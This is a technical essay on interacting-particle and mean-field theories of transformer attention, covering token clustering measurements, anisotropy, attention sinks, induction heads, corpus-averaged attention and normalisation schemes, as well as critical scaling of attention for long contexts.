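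The cluster counts need particular caution because the experiments let two tokens count as a cluster, and with that setting HDBSCAN can find small groups even in data without structure. In a text of 450 tokens, 50 clusters containing half the tokens would average four or five tokens each. Some of these clusters may be copies of one word, such as "the", whose starting vectors differ only by position.

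The effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens, and most of the texts had between 300 and 512. This might be why models with vectors of very different dimensions all had a rank near 250, which the author found strange. The models are also old and small by current standards. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers and dates from 2019.

### High cosines without clusters

Suppose every token vector is the sum of a common vector c and an individual part r, where the individual parts all have the same length and are at right angles to c and to each other. The cosine between any two tokens is then

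|c|² / (|c|² + |r|²).

The cosine between any two tokens is 0.9 if c is three times as long as r, and 0.99 if c is ten times as long. By the threshold in the July experiments, the tokens would be about to merge in both cases, but subtracting c leaves them at right angles.

Attention can still distinguish such tokens, because a component shared by all the keys adds the same amount to each of a query's scores and so leaves the attention weights unchanged. Tokens with a cosine of 0.99 have nearly finished clustering in the sphere model with identity matrices, but in a trained model with a large common vector, the differences that the model uses may be as large as ever.

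This happens in real models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states, using about a thousand sentences in each of ten languages. The average was 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. Nearly all random pairs must come from different sentences, which the model processes separately, so attention can't have pulled those tokens towards each other.

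In OPT-6.7B, an extreme case, the vectors point almost the same way, with an average cosine of 0.99, but their differences spread over thousands of dimensions. At one layer, it takes 3,477 of a possible 4,096 principal components to account for 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, two components account for 98%, but Holmström and colleagues found that removing them leaves a much more evenly spread cloud, which contains the information about which language a text is in.

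Models for code have the same problem. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder, each at the layer where the model's average was lowest, and subtracts the mean before any further analysis. The problem was known well before the ALBERT histograms. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions account for most of the variation in similarity, and that removing a single dimension can completely change which tokens look similar. Those dimensions had little effect on the models' behaviour.

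A better test of the particle reading compares tokens in the same text with tokens from different texts, because only tokens in the same text interact. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports both measurements for Llama models. Cosines between words in the same sentence rose with depth, but cosines between randomly sampled words followed a similar trend. Much of the rise therefore probably doesn't come from tokens attracting their neighbours.

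### One very long vector

Rank has a similar weakness, because one very long token vector can make all the tokens look collapsed. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the entropy of the singular values of the matrix of token vectors drops sharply, as if the vectors had collapsed onto a few directions, and it recovers near the end. The drop occurs because the first token's vector becomes between a thousand and ten thousand times longer within the first few layers, so its direction dominates the matrix.

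For example, if 500 token vectors are at right angles to each other, and the first has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1, the vectors have not clustered, but the number of directions depends heavily on how we count them.

| How the directions are counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values | 1.01 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 15 |
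| Either formula, after scaling every vector to length 1 | 500 |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use squared singular values, which are the most sensitive to a long vector. To check the cause, they removed the first feed-forward layer's update to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and heads stopped concentrating their attention on the first token. In Pythia, the long vector appears about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run.

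This affects how strongly tokens interact, but it isn't clustering in the sense of the sphere models, where all vectors have length one. The first token has a value vector close to zero, so a head that gives it most of the weight adds almost nothing to the other tokens. This might also explain why, in the July experiments, tokens outside the clusters received almost 90% of the attention in the later layers of trained GPT-2 Large. In the sphere models, a token that receives a lot of attention attracts the others, but a trained model can use such a token to switch the attraction off.

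### Do the newer measurements agree?

The measurements agree most about the last layers. *ShiftRAG* (2026) measured the covariance between tokens and the effective rank in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. With depth, tokens generally became more alike, and the rank fell or stayed low. The trend was clearest in the late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that token vectors return to similar lengths there, so the first token's long vector is less likely to explain the trend. In the July experiments, GPT-2's tokens also moved closer together in the last layers, and their effective rank dropped abruptly.

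Isobe and colleagues predict a different order, with clustering in the early and middle layers and a possible escape near the output. They note that their simulations aren't measurements on pretrained models. In trained GPT-2 Large, the order was nearly the reverse, although those cosines may include a common component that changes with depth.

There is less agreement about the early and middle layers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) aims to study the empirical measure of the particle reading directly. It estimates the dimension of the token cloud at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, using 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The dimension rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) describes a similar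 expansion and contraction.

The main estimate in this study uses the ratio between a token's distances to its fourth-nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change these distances, so the estimate avoids the problem with cosines. But shrinking the whole cloud doesn't change the ratio either, so the estimate can't detect tokens that contract evenly towards a point. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that any finite set of points strictly has dimension zero. The estimates instead describe the shape of the cloud at the scale of a few neighbours.

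*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) comes close to testing the mean-shift comparison, in which each token moves towards regions where tokens are dense. For every word in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the vectors at all positions just before that word, then followed the averages through the layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, the averages moved towards higher density 48% of the time, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each movement with the density around a different word. Between 4% and 45% of the motion that the fitted model explained was rotation, which can't be the gradient of any potential.

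The individual positions, without averaging, showed almost no movement towards density either. This counts against a single landscape that draws all tokens into the same dense regions. But Quemy measures density over a whole corpus, while attention acts within one text, so tokens in one text could still cluster.

According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the last token's vectors in two different long sequences can become arbitrarily close. If a token spread its attention evenly over 10,000 others, for example, changing one of them would alter the average by only a ten-thousandth of that change. The clustering theorems, however, concern tokens within one input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) shows that if all the tokens within an input collapse, the last token's vectors also become close across inputs, so closeness across inputs is weaker evidence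 of clustering than collapse within one.

### Models that repeat their layers

Several recent language models apply the same block of layers many times, much as ALBERT does. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for 128 repetitions on 256 mathematics problems. In Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to repeat its layers, the vectors quickly reached a point where further repetitions barely changed them. In Ouro, the vectors kept drifting.

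A token has settled when its vector stops moving, but different tokens can settle in different places, so settling doesn't imply clustering. Unlike the sphere models, the three models that settled also feed the original input back in at every repetition. Two tokens with the same vector but different inputs would generally separate again at the next repetition, so a single cluster is no longer a natural place for them to settle.

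In untrained 12-layer networks, Blayney and colleagues found that feeding the input back in produced stable fixed points with most kinds of normalisation. When the input was not fed back in, no configuration was stable. One unstable network appeared to converge by cosine similarity, but only because its vectors grew so long that each update hardly changed their direction.

Designers of depth-recurrent transformers treat collapse as a practical problem. The model in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) feeds the input back in to stop the vectors from drifting away from it, and uses extra normalisation that earlier work reported as a fix for collapsing hidden states.

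Tokens also settle in a less regular order than in the theory of causal masking, where the proofs deal with the tokens one after another. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that in Huginn, later tokens can come close to their fixed points before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the depth at which it settled was only 0.14.

### Useful summaries or a tendency to collapse?

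Some mathematicians think a transformer summarises its input by clustering tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that the final distribution of tokens encodes the probabilities of the next word, so a few clusters would mean a few likely continuations. Rigollet also considers several clusters desirable.

*Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and its Role in Sentiment Analysis* (Alcalde Zafra, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2025) gives the most concrete example, a small, fully interpretable transformer that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model takes context into account by gathering words with little meaning of their own around "leader" words, which carry the most meaning. This demonstrates that clustering can be useful, but the model was designed with the clustering theory in mind.

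Experiments on general-purpose models give the theory some support. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models lists of data points that fell into groups, and found matching blocks in the attention weights of the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B sorted the points with 74% accuracy when asked to, while a standard clustering algorithm applied to its attention weights reached 85%. The 85% figure depends on choosing the best layers. The groups were also found in the attention weights, so the token vectors themselves may not have clustered. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a text raises the peak dimension of its token cloud, which suggests that meaningful text gives the cloud a simpler shape.

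On the opposite view, clustering is a side effect that training must limit. A language model predicts the next word at every position, and most positions need different predictions, so tokens that merge completely lose information the model needs. *ShiftRAG* argues that token alignment in late layers makes language models worse at representing documents for search. *TIDE* (2026) used a Llama-type model with a billion parameters to compare sentences that differed in a single word. When that word was a number, the vectors stayed close even in the last layer, and the paper proves that no feed-forward layer can separate such a pair without destabilising other inputs.

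But attention can also keep tokens apart by itself, so separate clusters in a trained model don't prove that something is counteracting it. In one two-token example in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, the first token settled in a direction that the value matrix favours, but the second settled somewhere else in about 38% of random starts.

The two views predict different results if we merge the vectors in a cluster. To test them, one could replace each token vector in a cluster with the cluster's average, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. As a control, one would move the same vectors by the same distances in random directions. If averaging does much less harm than the random moves, the model doesn't need the differences within the cluster, and the cluster works as a summary. If averaging does at least as much harm, later layers use information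 in those small differences. The test should exclude clusters made of copies of one word and examine each layer separately, since clusters could work as summaries in the middle layers but hinder prediction in the last ones.

Whether training counteracts a tendency to collapse is a separate question. One could test this by measuring, at several points during training, how much attention and the feed-forward part each change the distances between tokens after subtracting the common vector. If trained attention still pulls tokens together while the feed-forward part pushes them apart, then training does counteract a collapse. If trained attention itself spreads the tokens out, training has instead removed the pull. Comparing trained with random weights can't distinguish these cases, since every weight differs between the two networks.

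## What does an averaged picture of attention miss about a language model?

An average of a model's attention over many texts describes how the model usually treats each word. It loses most of what depends on how words are arranged in a particular text, such as which surname followed a first name a page earlier. Theories that treat attention as a symmetric attraction between tokens also lose this, but for a different reason. Both problems appear in the induction head, a simple copying mechanism.

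### An induction head, step by step

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, the head finds that B and makes the model more likely to predict it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

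A single layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at first, so the second A's query has nothing to match in B's key. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies the earlier token's content into a separate part of the later token's vector. B's vector then also contains a record of A.

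We can follow the calculation for the text A B C A. Let A, B and C be unit vectors at right angles to one another. Each token's vector has three blocks of entries: the token itself, its predecessor and the prediction of the next token. The induction head takes its query from the first block and its key from the second. The last column gives the final token's attention weights for β = 5.

| Position | Query (the token itself) | Key (its predecessor) | Weight from position 4 |
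|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0.007 |

The final token's query matches only the key at position 2. The value comes from the first block, where the token at position 2 stores B, and the output matrix writes it into the third block. The update is 0.98B plus small amounts of A and C, and the model's last step uses it to raise the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues call the matching half of a head its query-key circuit and the copying half its output-value circuit.

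The attraction picture describes this badly. With identity matrices and the original token vectors, the final A would give almost all its weight to itself and the earlier A, and B would get no more weight than C. In the induction head, the kernel from position 4 to position 2 is e⁵, or about 148, but the kernel from position 2 to position 4 is 1, even without a causal mask.

We could make the kernel symmetric by adding the query-key products for the two directions. The final token would then also match position 3, which holds C, the final token's predecessor. The head would divide the final token's attention almost equally between B and C instead of singling out B. The symmetry score that Saponati and colleagues measured doesn't detect this kind of structure. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of this head's query-key matrix are equally large, so its score is zero, the same as for random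 weights.

The update also doesn't move the final token towards the token it attends to. The update lies entirely in the third block, which is empty in the vector at position 2, so it is at right angles to that vector. Real models use subspaces instead of separate blocks. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head typically reads from and writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, so different heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap.

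### How common is this mechanism?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of this improvement disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but they called this hypothesis preliminary, and their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

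Some heads that copy random sequences also match more abstract patterns. Olsson and colleagues found one that, when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, attended to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

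Models can also build induction heads in different ways. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that any one of three previous-token heads was enough to bring at least one strong induction head above chance, so the wiring is redundant. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version that finds where the current token appeared before and then shifts the query one place forward. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens. A mask has no content of its own, so an earlier head must add information from a neighbouring token to the query as well as to the key.

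### Averaging a head over a corpus

In a one-layer model without feed-forward parts, if we ignore position, the query-key product of two tokens depends only on which vocabulary entries they are, so a table with one row and one column per entry would contain every product. In deeper layers the product can depend on the rest of the text, but we can still average a head's attention and see how much such a table explains.

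Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, did this for trained language models. They ran each model on 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text. For every head, they computed P(s, t), the average total weight that a token of type s gives to all tokens of type t in its context, where a type is a vocabulary entry. If t is absent, the weight counts as zero. They also averaged the vectors of all tokens of type t to get its centroid, c(t). The head's average update to type s is then approximately

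Σₜ P(s, t) v(c(t)),

where v stands for normalisation followed by the value and output matrices. This assumes that the attention a type receives is unrelated to the value it carries in a given text, and that applying v to an average vector gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs of v.

This corpus mean field differs from the mean-field limit, which takes the number of tokens to infinity. Adler and colleagues keep the model's width, depth and number of tokens fixed and average over texts. Their particles are vocabulary entries, each located at the average of all its uses, rather than tokens in one text as in the limit.

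To test the average, they started from the input vectors of the 1,000 most common types, which cover about two thirds of the text. They predicted the centroids at every later layer from P, the value and output matrices, and the model's feed-forward layers, without correcting the predictions along the way. They then compared the predictions with the true centroids after subtracting the mean of all centroids, which avoids the inflated cosines from the previous section. The table gives the cosine averaged over layers.

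| How the prediction handles attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Word co-occurrence within five positions | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| The same average for every query type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| No context: each type runs through the model alone | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

The measured average did best in all three models. But in GPT-2, running each type through the model on its own already gave 0.797, so much of the path there comes from the word itself and the feed-forward layers. Attention makes a larger difference in Qwen-3-14B. That model's very low co-occurrence figure is partly due to numerical instability, and holding a few unusually large vector entries at their average values raises it to 0.498.

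The errors are sizeable even when the cosines are high. In GPT-2, the average distance between the predicted and true centroids was 43% of the centroids' average distance from their common mean, and in Qwen-3-14B it was 64%.

The method was less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine of 0.719, and broke down on Llama-3.2-3B, with 0.499. For one layer at a time, the averaged attention was about as accurate as in the other models. The main error came instead from applying the feed-forward part once to an average vector, rather than to each token before averaging. In one early layer of Llama-3.2-3B, this multiplied the error by 17, and about 25 of the 8,192 hidden units caused nearly all of the nonlinear part of that growth.

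For GPT-2, the average that Adler and colleagues call a compressed description contains more numbers than the model's 124 million parameters, because each of the 144 heads needs a table of about a million entries. It does simplify the computation, by making the attention weights constant.

The centroids also describe less of the variation between token vectors in deeper layers. In GPT-2, a token's type explains 90% of the variance in its vector at the input but only about 25% by layer 11. In Gemma-2 2B, the share falls from 85% to about 15%. The remaining variance comes from differences between uses of the same token, which a centroid can't represent.

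### Before and after induction appears in training

For their experiment on training, Adler and colleagues used a second average, which adapts to each text. This context-conditional mean field takes the average weight that one token type gives to each occurrence of another, then rescales these weights so that they sum to one over the tokens in the text. Each token contributes the average value of its type. The result depends on which tokens the text contains and how often, but not on their order.

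Suppose one text begins "Anna Lee met Mark Hill" and another "Anna Hill met Mark Lee", and "Anna" then appears again in both. An induction head would attend to "Lee" in the first text and "Hill" in the second. The mean field gives the same output for both, because they contain the same words. An unmasked particle model without position encodings also gives the same output for both, because the two texts have the same empirical measure.

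Adler and colleagues studied Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters at 19 points in training. They replaced the output of every head with this mean field for tokens of the 1,000 most common types, which make up about 65% of positions, and left attention unchanged for other tokens. They then measured the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token.

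During the first 100 or so training steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, while the models' own loss fell by more than 3. Attention was still close to uniform at that stage, so almost any fairly even average would have fitted. At initialisation, the weight a head gave to different types varied by a factor of about 1.5, compared with more than 20 at the end of training. The match would be even weaker evidence if attention hardly affected predictions early in training. Removing attention altogether would test this.

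The two losses separated after about step 128. This happened after the same amount of training text in all three models, despite their very different sizes. The gap grew rapidly before and during steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. After roughly 100 billion tokens of training, it was 2.49 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.81 for the largest, so the replacement typically made the correct next token 12 to 17 times less likely. OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training data, had a gap of 2.66.

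The gap begins well before the induction window, so induction heads probably don't cause all of it. The mean field ignores token order, so any head that relies on position can depart from it, including the previous-token heads that induction heads need. Across heads in the smallest Pythia model, Adler and colleagues found no significant correlation through step 256 between a head's deviation from the mean field and its score on a test of induction. The correlation then rose to 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed.

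### Unusual routing and unusual values

A head can depart from its average because it attends to different tokens than usual or because those tokens carry unusual values. For a given text, let Aₜ be the head's actual weight on type t and Âₜ the weight under the mean field. Let vₜ be the value that t carries in this text and μₜ its average value over the corpus. Then

actual output − mean-field output = Σₜ (Aₜ − Âₜ) vₜ + Σₜ Âₜ (vₜ − μₜ).

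The first sum is the effect of unusual routing, and the second is the effect of contextualised values, which contain information from the surrounding text.

Suppose a text contains two types whose values are single numbers, normally 1 and 0. The mean field gives each a weight of 0.5, so it predicts an output of 0.5. In this text, the first type has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and the actual output is 1.8. The output deviates from the prediction by 1.3. By the formula, 0.8 of this comes from routing and 0.5 from values.

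But the split depends on which values we multiply the difference in weights by. The formula uses the values in this text. If we use the usual values instead and adjust the second sum to match, routing accounts for only 0.4 and values for 0.9. Adler and colleagues found that routing was consistently the larger part, which may be partly due to their choice of formula.

They applied the split to induction prompts, which repeat part of a sequence of random tokens, and to few-shot prompts, which give five examples of a task, such as "hot:cold", before a new word. As controls, they used ordinary web text and random tokens without a repeat. Each head's deviation is one minus the cosine between its actual and mean-field outputs. The table gives averages over heads and prompts.

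| Model | Prompt | Deviation | From routing | From values | Extra loss under the mean field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Induction | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| | Few-shot | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| | Ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| | Random tokens | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Induction | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 14.01 |
| | Few-shot | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 18.02 |
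| | Ordinary text | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.36 |
| | Random tokens | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.00 |

The deviation from average attention is largest for the prompts that depend most on context. Shuffling the context shows a similar pattern, raising GPT-2's loss by 7.09 on induction prompts and by 0.20 on random tokens. But random tokens also produce a lot of unusual routing, because they look nothing like the text used to compute the averages. In GPT-2 their total deviation is no smaller than that of ordinary text. The deviation also separates kinds of prompts much better than individual prompts within a kind, where it barely predicts how much shuffling raises the loss.

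When GPT-2's 144 heads are ranked by their deviation from the mean field, three induction heads are in the top 20, while the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom. A previous-token head follows the same rule everywhere, and its average over a corpus is a table of which words tend to follow which. The mean field can therefore reproduce the head's average output, even though it can't tell which word comes before a token in a particular text. Heads that carry information about a token's absolute position also rank high, taking five of the top seven places.

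### Deviations as function vectors

If a deviation contains what the model has inferred from its context, adding it to another prompt should transfer that information. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had already shown something similar for the whole outputs of attention heads. They gave models examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and averaged each head's output over many such prompts. To find the important heads, they inserted these averages one at a time into runs where the examples had scrambled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

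The sum of the chosen heads' average outputs is a function vector. When Todd and colleagues added it to a prompt with no examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They tested only questions the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

Adler and colleagues subtracted the corpus mean field from each head's average output on a task. They then picked the heads with the longest remaining vectors and summed those vectors. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no search over interventions. The table compares the two methods on Gemma-2 2B. The last column shows the better of the two combinations that use the heads from one method and the vectors from the other.

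| Task | Method of Todd and colleagues | Deviation method | Better mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Capital cities | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The deviation method did better on four tasks but failed almost completely on capitals and currencies. The mixtures look best partly because the column shows only the better one, chosen after the results were known. On GPT-J, the two methods did about equally well on all three tasks tested. In GPT-2, which is much smaller, the vector for capitals made the model name a capital city for all 120 test questions, but almost never the right one.

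These results show that deviations can carry a task from one prompt to another, but not that the heads responsible can be found by looking for large deviations on ordinary text. In Gemma-2 2B, four heads that the deviation method selected for at least one task were among the 15 with the smallest deviations on web text.

A function vector is itself an average, but over prompts that all call for the same task, whereas averaging over a whole corpus mixes many tasks. A function vector's effectiveness also depends on position. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and found that effective ones tended to appear only at the colons that cue an answer.

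### What the exact equations keep

A defender of the particle reading can answer that none of this counts against the exact equations. The calculation for A B C A used only the attention formula from the first section, with suitable matrices. The split into routing and values is also exact, so adding both parts to the mean field recovers the head's true output. A particle system can therefore contain induction heads if it has separate matrices for each head and layer and accounts for word order.

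Particular simplifications cause these losses. In the example, a symmetric kernel divided the weight between B and C, and an identity value matrix would have moved the final token towards B's token instead of writing a prediction elsewhere. A corpus average keeps the geometry of words across many texts but discards how the words are arranged in any one text. The mean-field limit is a problem even when particles keep position labels, because the one token immediately before another holds a vanishing share of the mass.

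The answer is sound, but it gives up the theorems on energy and clustering, which depend on simplifications like these.

A more detailed average might keep some of the lost computation. The corpus mean field labels each particle only by its vocabulary entry, so it drops the preceding word, which an induction head compares with the current word. An average over pairs of adjacent words would keep it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words has a million such pairs, but an ideal induction head follows the same rule for all of them. It attends to the second word of a pair if the first is the same as the current word. Heads that match topics or translations would need other labels, and choosing them requires some idea of what the heads do.

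## What has the particle or integral picture predicted or helped to build?

The particle picture has explained three things engineers had already noticed: normalising before attention works well in deep models, attention needs sharpening for long inputs, and language models tend to make less use of the middle of a long input. It has also suggested new architectures, but their gains have mostly been small or required a lot of computation. The integral picture has contributed mainly to the neural operators used for physical fields.

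### Where to normalise

Engineers call the original transformer's placement of normalisation Post-LN, and that of GPT and LLaMA models, which comes before attention, Pre-LN.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, compare six schemes by writing each token as x = rθ, where r is its length and θ its direction. They leave out the feed-forward part and set Q, K and V to the identity. Let A be the attention average of the directions. Under Pre-LN a token moves with velocity A. The part of A along θ changes the token's length, and the rest turns it:

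dr/dt = ⟨θ, A⟩ and dθ/dt = P_θA / r.

Long vectors therefore turn more slowly under Pre-LN, while under Post-LN the length stays at one.

In the equal-angle case, let ε = 1 − ρ be the gap between the tokens' common cosine and 1. When ε is small, Post-LN gives dε/dt ≈ −2ε, so the gap shrinks like exp(−2t). Under Pre-LN, A is then almost equal to θ, so r grows at a rate of about 1 and is roughly t after a long time. This gives dε/dt ≈ −2ε/t, so the gap shrinks only like 1/t².

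For example, suppose the tokens have length 1 and start 26° apart (a cosine of 0.9). Under these approximations, after 10 units of time they are about 2.3° apart with Pre-LN and 0.001° apart with Post-LN.

The same calculation covers the other schemes. The third column gives the number that divides the turning rate P_θA.

| Scheme | What it normalises | Divisor | How the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
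| Post-LN | The sum of vector and update | 1 | exp(−2t) |
| Pre-LN | The input to attention | r | 1/t² |
| Mix-LN | As Post-LN in early layers, then as Pre-LN | 1, then r | 1/t² |
| Peri-LN | The input to attention and its output | r\|A\| | 1/t² |
| nGPT, with a constant learned factor α | The output of attention and the sum | \|A\|/α | exp(−2αt) |
| Square-root scaling | As Post-LN, with updates that shrink with depth | √(t + 1) | exp(−4√t) |

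The paper's discussion of its theorem lists nGPT among the slow schemes and leaves out Peri-LN, but for constant α the theorem itself implies that Peri-LN is slow and nGPT is not.

Karagodin and colleagues single out Peri-LN because it also moves tokens early on. If a token spreads its attention over many mutually perpendicular vectors, their average is very short, and Peri-LN scales it back up to length one. With 1,000 mutually perpendicular tokens of length one and β = 1, the cosine between any two tokens initially rises at a rate of 0.063 under Peri-LN and 0.002 under Pre-LN. With 32 tokens and β = 9, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the average is already close to length one and the two rates are nearly equal.

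Karagodin and colleagues checked the calculation on transformers with random weights, and the average cosine evolved much as the equal-angle equation predicts. According to Rigollet, the vectors had 512 entries and there were fewer tokens than entries, so the test was close to the equal-angle case. The result is good evidence about networks before training.

Trained networks do not all behave this way. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model discussed earlier uses Pre-LN, yet most of its tokens turned by similar angles at every middle layer. If the updates had stayed the same size while the vectors grew, the angles would have shrunk with depth. In other large models, the deeper layers do change their input very little, and engineers can remove some of them with little loss in performance. Karagodin and colleagues count this as a known weakness of deep models. The factor 1/r can therefore delay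 the merging of tokens but also leave deeper layers with little effect.

None of this was predicted, since GPT-2 used Pre-LN in 2019, and Karagodin and colleagues cite a report that Gemma 3 already used Peri-LN. The slowing follows from splitting a vector into length and direction, whatever the update represents. Only the rates in the last column depend on the particle model, in which attention pulls tokens together.

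### Sharper attention for longer inputs

With a fixed β, attention spreads out as the input gets longer, because each added token adds to the softmax denominator. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask how fast β must grow with the number of tokens n to prevent this.

Suppose all pairs of tokens have the same cosine ρ. A token's weight on itself is proportional to e^β, and its total weight on the others is proportional to (n − 1)e^(ρβ). If β = γ log n, these become n^γ and roughly n^(1+γρ). They are equal when

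γ = 1 + γρ, or γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If γ is smaller, for large n the other tokens get almost all the weight, and every token receives nearly the same average. If γ is larger, each token attends almost only to itself, so attention has almost no effect.

At the threshold, half the weight stays on the token and half is spread over the rest. The output is then ½xᵢ + ½m, where m is the average of all the tokens. For large n, the dot product of m with itself or with any token is ρ. The squared length of the output is therefore (1 + 3ρ)/4, and the dot product of two different outputs is ρ, which gives a cosine of

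4ρ/(1 + 3ρ).

For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2 and the output cosine is 0.8, so a single layer narrows the angle between tokens from 60° to 37°. The next table shows how sharp the transition is at realistic lengths.

| γ | Weight on itself, n = 1,000 | Output cosine | Weight on itself, n = 1,000,000 | Output cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
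| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

At a thousand tokens there is still a fairly wide range between averaging everything and doing nothing. The formula also gives the number of tokens at which a head crosses the threshold, which for β = 10 and ρ = 0.5 is e⁵, or about 148.

These figures leave out the skip connection. If the old vector has length 1 and the layer adds the attention output to it, the output cosine is 0.64 at the threshold and 0.8 below it, so the tokens no longer merge in one step. If the old vector has length 10, as it might under Pre-LN, the cosine below the threshold is only 0.55. A large residual vector therefore keeps a badly scaled attention layer from merging the tokens, at least for a while.

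Chen and colleagues relax the assumption of equal angles to allow cosines between ρ₁ and ρ₂. Tokens then draw together if γ < 1/(1 − ρ₁), and attention becomes inactive if γ > 1/(1 − ρ₂). For cosines from 0.1 to 0.8, those limits are about 1.1 and 5, and this theorem doesn't settle what happens between them.

Engineers were using such a scaling before the theorem was proved. Chen and colleagues list Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT as multiplying the scores by a factor of order log n, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, as using (log n)². They present their result as a justification for YaRN as well, but the orders don't match. Under (log n)², γ grows like log n and eventually passes any fixed threshold, so tokens would effectively stop interacting. This hardly matters in practice, because YaRN's multiplier is only about 1.8 for a context 32 times longer than in training.

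Other assumptions about the tokens lead to other scalings. Chen and colleagues discuss a model with random Gaussian scores, where the critical β grows like √(log n). In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) the tokens are random points in d dimensions. Softmax gives substantial weight only to tokens within a distance of about 1/√β from the query, and the number of tokens in that region is of order nβ^(−(d−1)/2). Keeping this number constant requires

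β ≈ n^(2/(d−1)).

Going from a thousand to a million tokens doubles log n and multiplies √(log n) by about 1.4. The third rule multiplies β by about 1.25 if d = 64, but by 1,000 if d = 3. The rules differ because they are based on different assumptions about the competing tokens. In the equal-angle model, extra tokens are never closer than ρ, whereas among random points the nearest competitor gets closer as n grows. Choosing between the rules for a trained model would require measuring how a head's highest scores change with the length of the text.

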